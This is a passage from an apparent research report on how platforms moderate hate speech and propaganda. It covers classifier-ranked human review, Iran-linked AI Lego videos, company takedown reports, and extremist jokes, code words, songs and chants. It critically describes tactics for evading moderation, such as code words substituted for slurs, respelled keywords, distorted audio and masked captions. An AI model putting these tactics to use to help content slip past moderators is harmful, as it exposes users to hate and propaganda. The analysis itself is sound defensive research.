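A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove posts automatically can still help human reviewers decide what to read first. Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets that the best model for each language scored highest contained about half of the hateful tweets. In a million tweets with the average rate of hate, reviewers who read that top 3.2% would find about 1,450 hateful tweets among 32,000, or about one in 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

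The researchers simulated a platform that works this way. They ranked tweets by multiplying each one's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning its likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Reviewers started at the top of the ranking. Three people checked each tweet, each person reviewing 100 tweets an hour, and the simulation assumed that they removed every hateful tweet they saw.

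Engagement with the hateful tweets was very concentrated. Two thirds of them had none after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the total. Reviewers could therefore prevent much of the exposure without finding most of these tweets.

With the staffing X reported in 2023, the simulated reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. They made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives the estimated yearly cost of preventing 80% of that engagement, beside the maximum fines the researchers used for comparison.

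| Tweets covered | Yearly cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.3% of revenue | 10% of revenue, under the UK's Online Safety Act |
| German | $21 million | €50 million, under a German law in force at the time |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | No single law covers them all |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude from this that hate persists on platforms because of how companies allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. Their staffing assumptions are cautious. If one person checked each tweet, at a rate of 200 an hour, the cost for all eight languages would fall from 7.9% to 1.3% of revenue.

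Other assumptions make the system look better than it would be in practice. The simulation does not account for reviewers' mistakes, although even the study's trained annotators often disagreed. It also uses the first ten minutes of engagement both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure the reviewers prevented. On a real platform, that engagement would already have happened by the time anyone could use it for ranking. The results therefore depend on early engagement predicting later engagement, which is plausible but was not tested in the simulation.

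Extra reviewers help only if the model ranks a hateful post high enough for them to reach it. On Twitch, AutoMod's strictest setting caught hardly any more implicit hate than its lowest active one, so a list ranked by a similar system would probably leave most of that hate near the bottom. People who disguise hate as jokes or use new code words could therefore escape review even on a platform with many more reviewers.

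However, Shukla and colleagues gave seven general language models Twitch's community guidelines, and AutoMod performed poorly by comparison. This supports the argument about resources, since better models already existed. But those models may cost more to run, and live chat leaves little time to analyse a message. Human review is also easier to arrange for tweets, which can attract readers for days, than for chat messages, which scroll out of sight within moments.

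The Twitter results are strong evidence that a company could greatly reduce exposure to hate with existing methods. They are less informative about disguised hate, because Tonneau and colleagues did not label the tweets for sarcasm, coded language or slurs. They have published the tweet IDs with the annotations and model scores, so researchers who can still retrieve the texts could add those labels and check whether the half of the hateful tweets ranked outside the top 3.2% contains more jokes and code words than the half ranked within it.

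## Propaganda in cartoons and music, and how platforms responded

A propaganda campaign usually depends on many accounts, or on one with a very large following. Platforms can remove those accounts based on their behavior, so whether a campaign stays online may have little to do with how classifiers scored its cartoons or songs.

### Explosive Media's change of style

The best-documented recent case is Explosive Media, a small outlet in Tehran. RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information campaigns, traces the outlet to June 2025 in its report *Explosive Media*. That month, the outlet opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram and published one-minute videos in Farsi, in which a host spoke to the camera about Iran's twelve-day war with Israel. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, the outlet switched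 to English and started using AI to make animations with Lego-style figures.

Middle East Eye's *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* describes a video in which Donald Trump throws a chair at American military figures while Iranian generals press a red button. The National describes another in which Trump has a nightmare about the consequences of bombing Iran, then cries as he eats a taco, a reference to the taunt that he always backs down.

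Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts, including RT's, promoted the first of these videos on X within twelve hours. Explosive Media then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky and several other services, including Spotify and SoundCloud. RRM Canada doesn't describe what Explosive Media published on the two audio platforms or estimate how many people listened, so the case provides evidence about cartoons but almost none about songs.

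RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users watched the videos in March 2026, mostly on TikTok. But it also calls this figure "total views", and if the average viewer watched five videos, 83 million views would represent fewer than 17 million people. RRM Canada thinks the true audience was larger, likely 200 million people, partly because platforms often removed the videos, but it doesn't explain how it calculated that number. Accounts in Russia or Iran were responsible for only about 4% of the views, so state media may have helped launch the videos but probably did little to keep them popular.

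### The link to the Iranian state

The evidence of a state link concerns one man, who hosted more than twenty of the Farsi videos. Instagram lists a user who strongly resembles him as a collaborator on a Lego-style video from March 2026. In 2024, that user worked on social media for the presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025, he appeared on a Telegram account of Jalili's and directed its subscribers to Explosive Media.

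RRM Canada concludes that the outlet is "likely linked" to Jalili, but in its summary it claims a direct link to the Iranian state. There is good evidence of a personal and political connection, but it doesn't show who pays for the videos or whether anyone in government approves them.

Explosive Media denies any link, calls itself independent and asks its audience for cryptocurrency donations. But according to The Jerusalem Post, its representative told the BBC in April that the Iranian government was a "customer", while denying that the government employed the group. The government could buy videos from the group without controlling it, so it is unclear how much control the government has.

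Whether Explosive Media is independent affects which rules apply. It published under its own name, unlike a network of accounts posing as Americans, and it may be an independent group of animators with strong political opinions. But if the state directs it, its claim of independence misleads viewers about whose message they are watching, and a rule against deception could apply even to a video that contains nothing false.

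### What YouTube and Instagram did

YouTube first suspended the channel on 27 March, a spokesperson told the news agency AFP. The channel seems to have returned or been replaced. Around 10 April, according to Combs in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*, the group wrote on X that YouTube had taken the channel down "again", this time for "violent content". Within about a week, YouTube confirmed the termination but instead cited its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams.

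YouTube did not explain how the channel had broken those policies. The National points out that they cover many things, including misleading thumbnails, comment spam, unauthorised use of other people's material and financial scams. Both explanations could be accurate, since YouTube might have acted against a particular video for violence and later closed the whole channel for deception. YouTube has not published the notices it sent to the group, so outsiders can't confirm this.

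Instagram's response is less clear. It blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April and then restored it. The Jerusalem Post, citing AFP, mentions American reports that Instagram had removed the group, but The National found the account still running on 16 April. The American reports may refer to the short block or to a separate decision. The group's X and Telegram accounts stayed up throughout this period.

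The videos kept circulating after the channel was removed. Iranian officials and embassies had shared them, and the British broadcaster GB News had posted one on TikTok, where it drew a large audience. RRM Canada also found a growning number of imitators. Some Lego-style propaganda did not come from Explosive Media at all, such as a video that Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, shared on 10 March. File matching would not catch new videos like these, and a platform might have good reason to let a news broadcaster show a clip that it had removed elsewhere.

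### The case for leaving the videos up

After the second removal, the group asked, "Are our Lego-style animations actually violent?" That is a fair objection if the animations were removed for violence, but not if they were removed for deception.

A better argument for the videos is that many of them are political satire. They ridicule a president who is waging a war, and a platform would be unlikely to remove the same jokes from an American comedian. People in the attacking countries also have an interest in knowing how the other side portrays the war. The White House has also published AI-made war imagery, including a video that mixed clips from the game *Call of Duty* with military footage. A general rule against such material would therefore apply to both governments.

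Some videos, however, made false claims, for example that Iran had captured the pilot of a downed American jet. One implied, without evidence, that Jeffrey Epstein and his associates had practised cannibalism. Satire also doesn't excuse hiding a sponsor, because viewers may judge a joke differently if they know a government commissioned it. RRM Canada also says the toy figures probably attracted many viewers under 16.

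A label that identified a suspected state link would address the concealment and keep the satire available. YouTube would need to be fairly confident of the link before applying a label, since the outlet disputes it. The Iranian government is in a weak position to complain about censorship because it cut off internet access for about 99% of its population during the same weeks, but viewers elsewhere have just as much interest in seeing the videos.

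### Whether the Lego style fooled a classifier

Explosive Media found an enormous audience after it changed its style, but that doesn't show that the toy figures got its message past moderation. RRM Canada reports only that the earlier Farsi videos had few viewers, not that platforms blocked them. If moderation wasn't holding the outlet back, it had little reason to disguise its message.

The language and intended audience also changed along with the style, in the first days of a war that dominated the news. State media promoted the first video, and the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* later covered the series. Comparing June 2025 with March 2026 therefore can't isolate the effect of the animation.

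Much of the message would have been allowed in plain words. Anyone may write on YouTube that Trump is losing the war and looks ridiculous, so a cartoon with the same message doesn't evade any rule. Violence is the most plausible exception, because a platform may restrict real footage of burning soldiers but permit the same scene with toys. But if the rule permits the cartoon, the classifier is right to let it through. A classifier might still fail to recognise animated violence that does break a rule. The small test with photographs redrawn as oil paintings suggests that this can happen, but nobody has reported it for these videos.

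RRM Canada cites two explanations for the videos' reach. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) credits their humour and their targeting of "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have ignored content about the war, while 404 Media points to Lego's worldwide familiarity. The group's representative gave a similar reason for choosing Lego, calling it "a world language".

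The removals are weaker evidence against the evasion theory than they seem, because YouTube could have closed the channel for deceptive practices even if its classifiers had given every video a low score. But if the group's account is correct, a person or an automated system at YouTube judged a toy animation to be violent, so the animated style did not get that video past moderation.

No public evidence shows whether the animations evaded a classifier. YouTube could test this by comparing its classifier scores for the animations with those for the same scripts spoken by a human host. Outside researchers could run a similar test on a commercial moderation service without publishing either version.

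### Why Meta removes networks for their behaviour

Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for covert campaigns in which a network of accounts works together and uses false identities to mislead people. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company removes these networks for their deception, regardless of what they post. The report's chapter on them doesn't mention Explosive Media but does cover an Iranian operation that used memes.

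That operation had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, used North American internet addresses to hide their location, and ran meme pages about politics. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes some of the memes as anti-Republican. The offence was pretending to be American, since an American could have posted similar memes without breaking any rule. Meta found the network through an internal investigation.

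Meta detected the networks in this chapter from behavioural and technical signals and from the connections between accounts. All of them used generative AI, and some produced "stylized animated content", but Meta does not suggest that animation helped any of them avoid detection. Russia's long-running Doppelganger campaign buys adverts that show a picture with a few words over it and no link. Meta calls these "memes to nowhere", and its automated systems usually block them before anyone sees them.

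One case in the chapter does involve a change of genre. A network based in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, wanted to avoid Meta's rules on political advertising. It paid for patriotic adverts that weren't about politics, used them to gather followers, and then put openly political posts in those followers' feeds without paying. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages before Meta removed the network. The rules covered only adverts, and these contained no political message, so a classifier that identified every advert correctly would still have let them through.

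Meta learned of other operations through tips. It found a Russian network built around a fake think tank after OpenAI shared information, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the same think tank. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes one investigation that began with information from Google and another, in Romania, that began inside Meta.

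Style seems to matter more where a rule bans the content itself. In its chapter on terrorism, Meta writes that coded language and "new visual styles" have historically slowed its enforcement, and that one terrorist network altered both text and images to get past automated systems and reviewers. Meta attributes most of its enforcement against such groups to routine checks of content, so defeating a classifier helps them more than it helps a covert political campaign. Meta gives no figures for how often these disguises worked, but says newer AI partly solves the problem because it relies less on memorised features.

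### Reports by TikTok, Google and OpenAI

Early in the 2026 war, many cheerful AI-made videos of Iranian women soldiers appeared on TikTok, including one that showed a soldier eating a burger while driving a military vehicle. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* identifies the videos as an apparent influence operation that drew 25 million views in days. Alethea, an American technology company, looked past the cheerful tone and noticed that most of the accounts had been created around February 2026 and that all the accounts used the same caption.

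ThePrint reports that TikTok removed all 52 flagged accounts for breaking its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content. Using AI may have hurt the operators, because it made their videos subject to an extra rule. Similar videos still kept appearing on TikTok and spread to Instagram and Facebook.

Google publishes much less detail. A typical entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives the number of YouTube channels Google closed, their language and whom they supported. One entry, for example, lists 40 channels that posted in Bengali in favour of Bangladesh's government. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) follows the same pattern. Readers can't tell from such entries whether the channels showed cartoons, songs or speeches, or how Google found them.

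OpenAI sees people making propaganda rather than posting it, which sometimes gives it access to the operators' own plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One asked for comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other asked for political cartoons about American tariffs and specified that they should show Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

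The first group also had ChatGPT edit its internal reports. In them, the operators wrote that attractive visual content would help them reach more people. To avoid detection, they planned to create believable everyday personas, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. The reports are unusually direct evidence of motive because the operators were writing for their own organisation. But the evidence comes from a single group, and most of the resulting posts drew little or no visible engagement.

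OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning the campaign, and the model refused. Two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI then found memes and cartoons on X, Pixiv and other sites that matched the report. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which suggests that the cartoons provided little protection.

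Another operation in the same OpenAI report defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators asked ChatGPT for text that would meet Meta's guidelines, which could mean disguising a forbidden claim or leaving it out. If the text did meet the guidelines, Meta's classifiers would have been right to pass it, and the only violation would have been using fake accounts to post it. The operators also removed the long dashes that many people associate with AI writing from at least one article, a change of style meant to hide who wrote the text rather than what it claimed.

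By contrast, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made far fewer AI images and turned to scripts for an artificial newsreader after Meta and OpenAI exposed its earlier work. Distinctive pictures may have made the network easier to recognise, although OpenAI does not give this as the reason for the change.

The table summarises the cases by company. None of them involves songs, as far as the companies describe the material.

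| Company and date | Cartoons or memes | Basis for removal | Evasion attributed to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2026 | Memes and animation | False identities and coordination | Only for terrorist content |
| TikTok, early 2026 | Humorous AI videos | Spam, fake engagement and AI content | No |
| Google, 2026 | Format not given | Coordinated influence operation | No |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Few images, mainly newsreader videos | Return of a known operation | No |
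| OpenAI, February 2026 | Memes and cartoons | Covert use of ChatGPT | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Comic strips and cartoons | Covert use of ChatGPT | No |

### Operation Undercut

Researchers outside the companies sometimes describe a format as a way to avoid moderation. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* examines Operation Undercut, which runs alongside Doppelganger and spreads AI-edited videos against Ukraine and its allies. The report identifies 24 TikTok accounts with about 8.2 million views and describes them as often using AI narration and "content masking to evade detection".

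DFRLab's examples of masking come from X, where accounts put political captions over unrelated viral videos or inserted their own material into them. DFRLab reasonably infers the purpose from the technique, but it did not compare how long masked and unmasked videos stayed up. Such edits may also defeat file matching rather than a classifier. On TikTok, the accounts posted most heavily from November 2024 until TikTok removed 22 of the 24 in late February 2025. The masking may have delayed their removal, or TikTok may not have investigated earlier.

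By 21 February 2025, X had suspended 95% of the accounts that posted sets of four captioned images and 73% of those that posted a single image or video. Video may have helped accounts avoid suspension, but the two groups also behaved differently. The 9,184 accounts in the first group posted about once each, and the group often produced more than a hundred posts within a few hours. The 942 accounts in the second group posted an average of 2.3 times each and paused at weekends. X could have suspended more of the first group because its behaviour was more conspicuous.

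The operation also used genre to disguise whole accounts. On the site America's Best Pics and Videos, its accounts posted propaganda alongside ordinary memes and gave the propaganda tags such as "funnymeme". DFRLab found that this made the operation harder to track in the accounts' feeds. A classifier that scored each video separately would be unaffected, but a moderator skimming the account might see only jokes.

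In *Cheap Tricks*, written for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns, including Undercut. They treated AI cartoons as a way to attract attention and did not claim that presenting a message as a cartoon helps it get past a classifier. The cartoons mostly failed to attract attention. Undercut's cartoons about Moldova's president during the country's September 2025 election gained no visible following, and neither did those from accounts probably linked to a Chinese operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had exposed.

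Explosive Media's success is therefore not typical of AI cartoons. In one of OpenAI's cases, a Russian operator generated seven short posts from a single prompt, and six appeared on different X accounts. One post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 on an account with 827. Since the posts came from the same batch, the difference in reach was probably due much more to the accounts than to the writing.

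View counts can also overstate real audiences. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a network of pro-China YouTube channels with 120 million views whose videos attracted little genuine engagement. DFRLab found the same stock comments repeated under Undercut's most-viewed TikTok videos and suspected that the operators had inflated the numbers. Nobody has reported similar inflation for Explosive Media, whose videos were widely reposted.

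### What takedown data can't show

A takedown report lists campaigns that a company caught and chose to publish. To find out whether cartoons help campaigns avoid detection, researchers would also need to know how many campaigns the company missed and how many of those used cartoons.

Suppose 100 campaigns are active and a company reports catching 20, of which five used cartoons. If only ten of the 100 used cartoons, the company caught half of the cartoon campaigns and 17% of the others, so cartoons made a campaign easier to catch. If 50 used cartoons, it caught 10% of those and 30% of the others, so cartoons may have helped. The published report would be identical in both cases. (The figures are invented.)

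The same problem affects totals by country. Meta has disrupted 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting. These numbers depend on where Meta's investigators looked and which networks they recognised, as well as how active each country was. A campaign that fooled both the classifiers and the investigators would not be counted.

Removing a network also doesn't show how classifiers scored its posts. Investigators may close hundreds of accounts for coordination even though every post passed the classifiers, either because the posts were allowed or because the classifiers missed a violation. To tell which, Meta would have to review the removed posts against its content rules and check which violations its classifiers had already flagged. Its threat reports don't include this breakdown.

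Meta reports that its system for finding links to terrorist publications, which uses a language model, has detected more than 100 such links with 100% precision. Meta does not estimate the system's recall, so these figures leave out the links it missed.

Meta does publish one kind of proportion, called prevalence, which estimates how much of what people view breaks a rule. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, Meta reported a recent fall from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Because prevalence comes from a sample of what people see, it can include violations that the classifiers missed, but only if reviewers recognise them. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise after Meta changed how it trained reviewers and how they worked. A cartoon whose meaning reviewers missed would count as harmless in these estimates. Meta's threat reports include no equivalent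 measure for covert campaigns.

Platforms may also remove or restrict the accounts of people who did nothing wrong. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking a dissident into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies, hoping to trigger X's automated enforcement. OpenAI found that X had restricted the dissident's account but could not confirm why. If the user's story is true, anyone who judged X's moderation by its number of enforcement actions would count this restriction as a success, even though the propaganda campaign caused it.

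## Extremist jokes, songs and code words on social platforms

Companies that take down propaganda rarely learn why its makers chose a cartoon or a song, but some extremists have explained their choice of style in writing. Two of these documents are public: a neo-Nazi website's guide for its writers and a call to action that a user posted on a message board.

### The Daily Stormer's style guide

The Daily Stormer is a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. In December 2017, a reporter obtained its 17-page style guide, along with transcripts of an online chat in which the site's administrator gave the guide to potential writers (HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*). The guide is good evidence of motive because Anglin was instructing his own writers rather than defending himself in public.

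Anglin asked for a light tone because most people dislike open rage. Newcomers "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not", he wrote in a passage quoted in Salon's *How neo-Nazis recruit* (2017). He expected readers to come for the "naughty humor" and gradually accept the message as writers repeated it. According to HuffPost, he admitted in the guide that the irony was a ploy and that he meant what he said.

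All of this concerns human readers. Anglin published his articles on his own site, so he did not need to get them past a platform's classifier. He also told writers to use racial slurs half-jokingly, and slurs would make a joke easier for many classifiers to catch. Twitch's AutoMod, for example, blocked every test post that contained an added slur.

Big If True's *The problem with covering the alt-right* (2017) nevertheless lists getting around social media restrictions among the guide's ultimate goals. This is plausible, since readers could share the site's memes on platforms that did moderate. But the passages Salon quotes are about winning people over and provide no evidence that the jokes lowered a classifier's score.

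### Operation Google

In September 2016, Google announced a machine-learning tool, developed by Jigsaw, to combat online harassment. On 22 September, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, responded by calling for "Operation Google". Participants would replace slurs with the names of internet companies and spread the habit to Twitter.

According to Quartz's *Alt-right trolls are using these code words for racial slurs online*, participants in the campaign wanted to evade the algorithms and also to make them block the companies' own names. These aims conflict, because evasion works only while the classifier treats the code word as harmless, but Google would censor its own name only if the classifier learned the new meaning. Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, reports that participants at first wanted everyone to know what the words meant. Many people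 then started using them in earnest.

Making Google censor itself would have turned over-blocking into a weapon. Suppose 10,000 posts a day mention a company and 50 of them use its name as a slur. A classifier that flagged the name every time would be right in only 0.5% of cases. (The numbers are invented.)

Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) found in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of 4chan's Politically Incorrect Forum* that the word "Google" appeared on the forum at more than five times its normal rate on the day of the call. The burst was over by 26 September, although use stayed somewhat above normal. The slurs were as common as before, so participants had added the code words rather than replacing the slurs with them. They had little reason to drop the slurs there, since the forum's moderators deleted almost nothing except off-topic threads.

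The campaign's most common hashtag appeared in only five of the 3.3 million tweets that Hine and colleagues collected for 23 September. This count misses tweets that used only the code words, and BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* found various accounts using them. Hine and colleagues concluded that the campaign succeeded mainly as propaganda, because the press covered it widely.

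Neither they nor the reporters tested whether the code words fooled a classifier. Couts wrote that Google's tool could already distinguish racist uses of the company's name from ordinary ones, but he cited no test. The early experiments on Perspective give some reason to doubt his claim, because negating an insult hardly changed its score.

### Deniability and evasion

Extremists can use humour both for deniability and to evade classifiers. Someone who makes a hateful joke can tell a moderator, an employer or a new reader that they weren't serious. The joke may also leave out words that would have raised the score a classifier gives it. A single joke can serve both purposes, but some observations point more to one than the other.

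| Observation | Purpose it points to |
|---|---|
| The jokes still contain slurs | Deniability |
| The group jokes just as much on its own website | Deniability |
| Authors say they were joking when someone objects | Deniability |
| The style changes soon after a platform changes its classifier | Evasion |
| Plain versions of the same jokes get much higher scores | Evasion |

The Daily Stormer guide fits the first two rows. Operation Google resembles the fourth, although its participants were reacting to an announcement and many wanted the classifier to learn the code. Testing the last row would require an experiment, such as scoring plain and comic versions of the same claims with a classifier and asking readers whether each author was serious.

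Some people may tell racist jokes mainly to attract viewers who might buy their products. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found AI-made videos on TikTok that mocked migrants. The creator of the most popular one, which had nearly 4 million views, also ran a TikTok shop that sold energy drinks and air fryer liners.

*Moderating manipulation* (Mattheis and Kingdon, 2023) describes three tactics that extremists use to get around moderation. They use numbers as codes, join communities that share some of their views, and sell merchandise, often presented as humorous. In "traditional wife" communities, for example, members can talk about tradition without mentioning race, which gives extremists among them some deniability.

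Mattheis and Kingdon searched material they had collected by hand for earlier projects for content that stayed online and spread widely. This is a reasonable way to describe tactics, but it can't show how often a tactic works because it leaves out failed attempts. Mattheis and Kingdon say that much of the content is probably "awful, but lawful" or borderline. Platforms may have left it up because their rules allowed it.

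### A dance tune and two hate songs on German TikTok

Gigi D'Agostino's 1999 dance track "L'amour toujours" has nothing to do with immigration, but people in Germany began using its tune to sing a slogan that demands the expulsion of foreigners. In May 2024, guests at a bar on the island of Sylt chanted the slogan while the track played, and a nationalist blogger posted a video of them on Telegram, according to MEMRI, a media monitoring group. News coverage then made the link between the song and the slogan widely known.

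People who know the slogan can now recognise it from the tune alone. A transcript of the original track contains nothing about foreigners, so a text classifier has nothing to detect. A platform could block the tune, but that would also remove videos by people who just like the song.

In *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, Geboers and Bösch (2025) studied how the far right used such sounds on TikTok around the German state elections of September 2024. They searched for nationalist and fascist hashtags and followed the sounds that the posts shared. In one network, most of the fascist accounts gathered around mainstream hits, including "L'amour toujours". When the researchers searched for that song directly, the first 50 results included a version mixed with speech praising Hitler, which users had copied into other posts 1,036 times.

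TikTok lets users reuse the sound of almost any post by pressing a button. Users can also upload the same recording under another name, so other copies stay online when TikTok removes one. The post with the Hitler speech later went offline, but Geboers and Bösch did not measure how long posts with "L'amour toujours" usually stayed online.

In late August 2024, researchers collected posts that used two songs with violent racist lyrics, and they checked the posts again in early October and early December. One song calls for killing people of Turkish descent, but its posts played only the instrumental introduction and challenged viewers to recognise it. The other sets lyrics about killing immigrants to a 1970s folk tune, and its posts included the lyrics.

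| Posts | Online in October | Online in December |
|---|---:|---:|
| Introduction only, with ambiguous pictures (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| Introduction only, with hateful text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| Violent lyrics, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Violent lyrics, with hateful text | 65% | 59% |

The two rows for the introduction compare disguised and open hate that use the same sound, which is rare in this field. The disguised posts were 23 percentage points more likely to be online in December. With so few posts, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points, even assuming that whether each post stayed online was independent of the others.

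Posts with violent lyrics mostly stayed online, but those that also had hateful text disappeared much more often. TikTok's systems, or the users who report posts, may detect hate more readily in text than in lyrics. This would fit the laboratory finding that audio moderation products can miss speech after small changes to its sound, although nobody has tested TikTok's own system on these songs.

Geboers and Bösch could not tell whether TikTok or the users had removed the missing posts, because TikTok's published removal records don't identify the posts. They also couldn't count posts that disappeared before late August, so if TikTok removes openly hateful text fastest, the comparison understates how much disguise helps posts stay up.

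However, some of the disguised posts may not have broken any rule. Many showed only motorbikes, tractors or work shoes, which had acquired a meaning among far-right users. A related study of motorbike posts with a different far-right sound found that only three of 36 accounts were clearly fascist. The rest may have copied the sound from other motorbike fans.

TikTok may also have limited the posts' reach without removing them. Its rules keep content that indirectly demeans a protected group out of the recommended feed, and the posts with the two songs averaged fewer than 2,000 plays. Geboers and Bösch suggest that TikTok had excluded the posts from the feed, so few people would have seen them and been able to report them.

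Singing a message openly may offer much less protection. UnHerd reported that "Je partira pas", a French song that tells migrants to leave, disappeared from TikTok in France after it became popular with young people. According to Brussels Signal's *Anti-migrant hit song defies censorship ahead of French elections* (2024), a right-wing influencer said that YouTube took down her version within 10 minutes. Neither outlet explains whether a classifier, a user report or something else led to the removals. The song kept spreading, helped by a video the politician Éric Zemmour posted of himself dancing to it. Maldita.es' *Anti-immigration songs across Europe* (2024) describes the French and German songs as part of a trend that also reached Spain.

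### Jihadist chants

A nasheed is an Islamic chant, usually sung without instruments. Many nasheeds have nothing to do with violence, but jihadist groups have long used the form in propaganda. In 2013, Islamic State founded a unit to produce them, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. TikTok launched four years later, so the group can't have chosen the genre to get past TikTok's classifiers. GNET's analysis of online communities in Southeast Asia suggests that sharing the chants gives supporters a sense of belonging.

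Supporters of jihadist groups may alter chants to avoid detection. For *The TikTok Caliphate*, by Karo, Divon and Hallinan, a researcher set up a TikTok account and trained its recommendations by searching for and liking jihadist material. Between January and July 2024, the researcher saved more than 300 videos that explicitly supported jihadist groups. The team identified five techniques, including distorting the sound of chants and placing propaganda inside popular memes.

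By October 2025, only 25 of the videos were still available. This doesn't suggest that the techniques kept videos online for long, but Karo and colleagues had not checked in between, so a video could have disappeared after a day or after a year. They also could not tell TikTok's removals from users' own deletions, and they say their data can't show how successful each technique was.

An earlier study by ISD, a research organisation that monitors extremism, shows how a sound can spread when people reuse it in new videos. Its researchers searched TikTok for the names of al-Qaeda and Islamic State ideologues and found 55 videos in three days, with more than 1.1 million views (ISD's *The original sounds of terrorist leaders*). Another 230 videos had reused their audio. The most copied track, part of a speech followed by a chant, appeared in 89 of them. Because the researchers searched by name,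 they probably missed videos whose makers had hidden the name.

Counting reused chants can also exaggerate the amount of propaganda. VOX-Pol's *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok* reports that people put one jihadist chant into memes and gaming clips until its original meaning faded. Videos with another chant were more reverent and paired it with images of conflict. A system that recognised only the sound would treat the gaming clips and the tributes to fighters alike.

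The largest collection is a list of 17,298 links to suspected terrorist audio, which Europol and investigators from 13 countries sent to 40 platforms in March 2026. The links led to more than 1,100 hours of material, including jihadist and violent right-wing speeches, songs and chants (Luxembourg Police's *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* (2026)). The platforms assessed the material against their own rules and had removed 77% of it when The Brussels Times' *Europol flags 17,000 terrorist propaganda links in largest audio crackdown* appeared.

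These removals are better evidence of a moderation failure than a researcher's opinion that a post should come down, because the platforms decided that the material broke their rules. They had either missed it or seen it earlier and left it up. eucrim's *Europol Coordinates Largest Action Against Audio-Based Terrorist Propaganda* notes that songs can seem merely cultural or inspirational compared with explicit speeches. But the investigators searched only for audio, so their results don't show whether platforms miss songs more often than videos or written posts.

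The text around a song may matter as much as the music in evading moderation. FDD, a think tank that advocates tougher action against terrorism, reports in *Time to Stop the Music* (2026) that some jihadist tracks on SoundCloud had millions of listens, and that some uploaders respelled words to get past keyword searches. Respelling would work just as well for a recorded speech.

### CyberWell's report on AI-made antisemitism

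CyberWell, an advocacy group that presses platforms to act against antisemitism, collected 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026 for *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026). Its own staff confirmed that each post was antisemitic. The posts had more than 30 million views in total. Platforms removed 63.5% of them overall. The removal rate was 88.2% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X.

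CyberWell says the posts that stayed up were typically implicit, relying on humour, coded language or stereotypes, or carrying a label such as "#satire". Humour may have protected these posts, but most of the surviving posts could also be implicit simply because most of the original posts were. If, for example, 230 of the 307 posts were implicit and platforms removed 63.5% of both implicit and explicit posts, about 112 would remain, 84 of them implicit. To rule this out, CyberWell would need to compare the removal rates of implicit and explicit posts on the same platform.

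The kind of harm could also explain part of the pattern. Much of the explicit material was violent, and CyberWell notes that platforms enforce their rules on violence more strictly than their rules on other hate speech. A joke that relies on a stereotype may stay up because it is less serious under those rules. CyberWell's definition of antisemitism may also cover posts that a platform's rules allow, and as an advocacy group, CyberWell has an interest in showing that platforms do too little.

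CyberWell, ISD and Europol could collect only what their staff recognised. Their collections are therefore unlikely to include jokes that only insiders understand, and probably over-represent clumsy disguises. Their work can show that particular material exists, how many people saw it and whether platforms act once someone points it out. Except for the comparison by Geboers and Bösch, none of these studies compares disguised posts with plain ones that have the same sound or message, so they provide little evidence of how much the disguise helped.

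### Satire and cartoons that Meta wrongly removed

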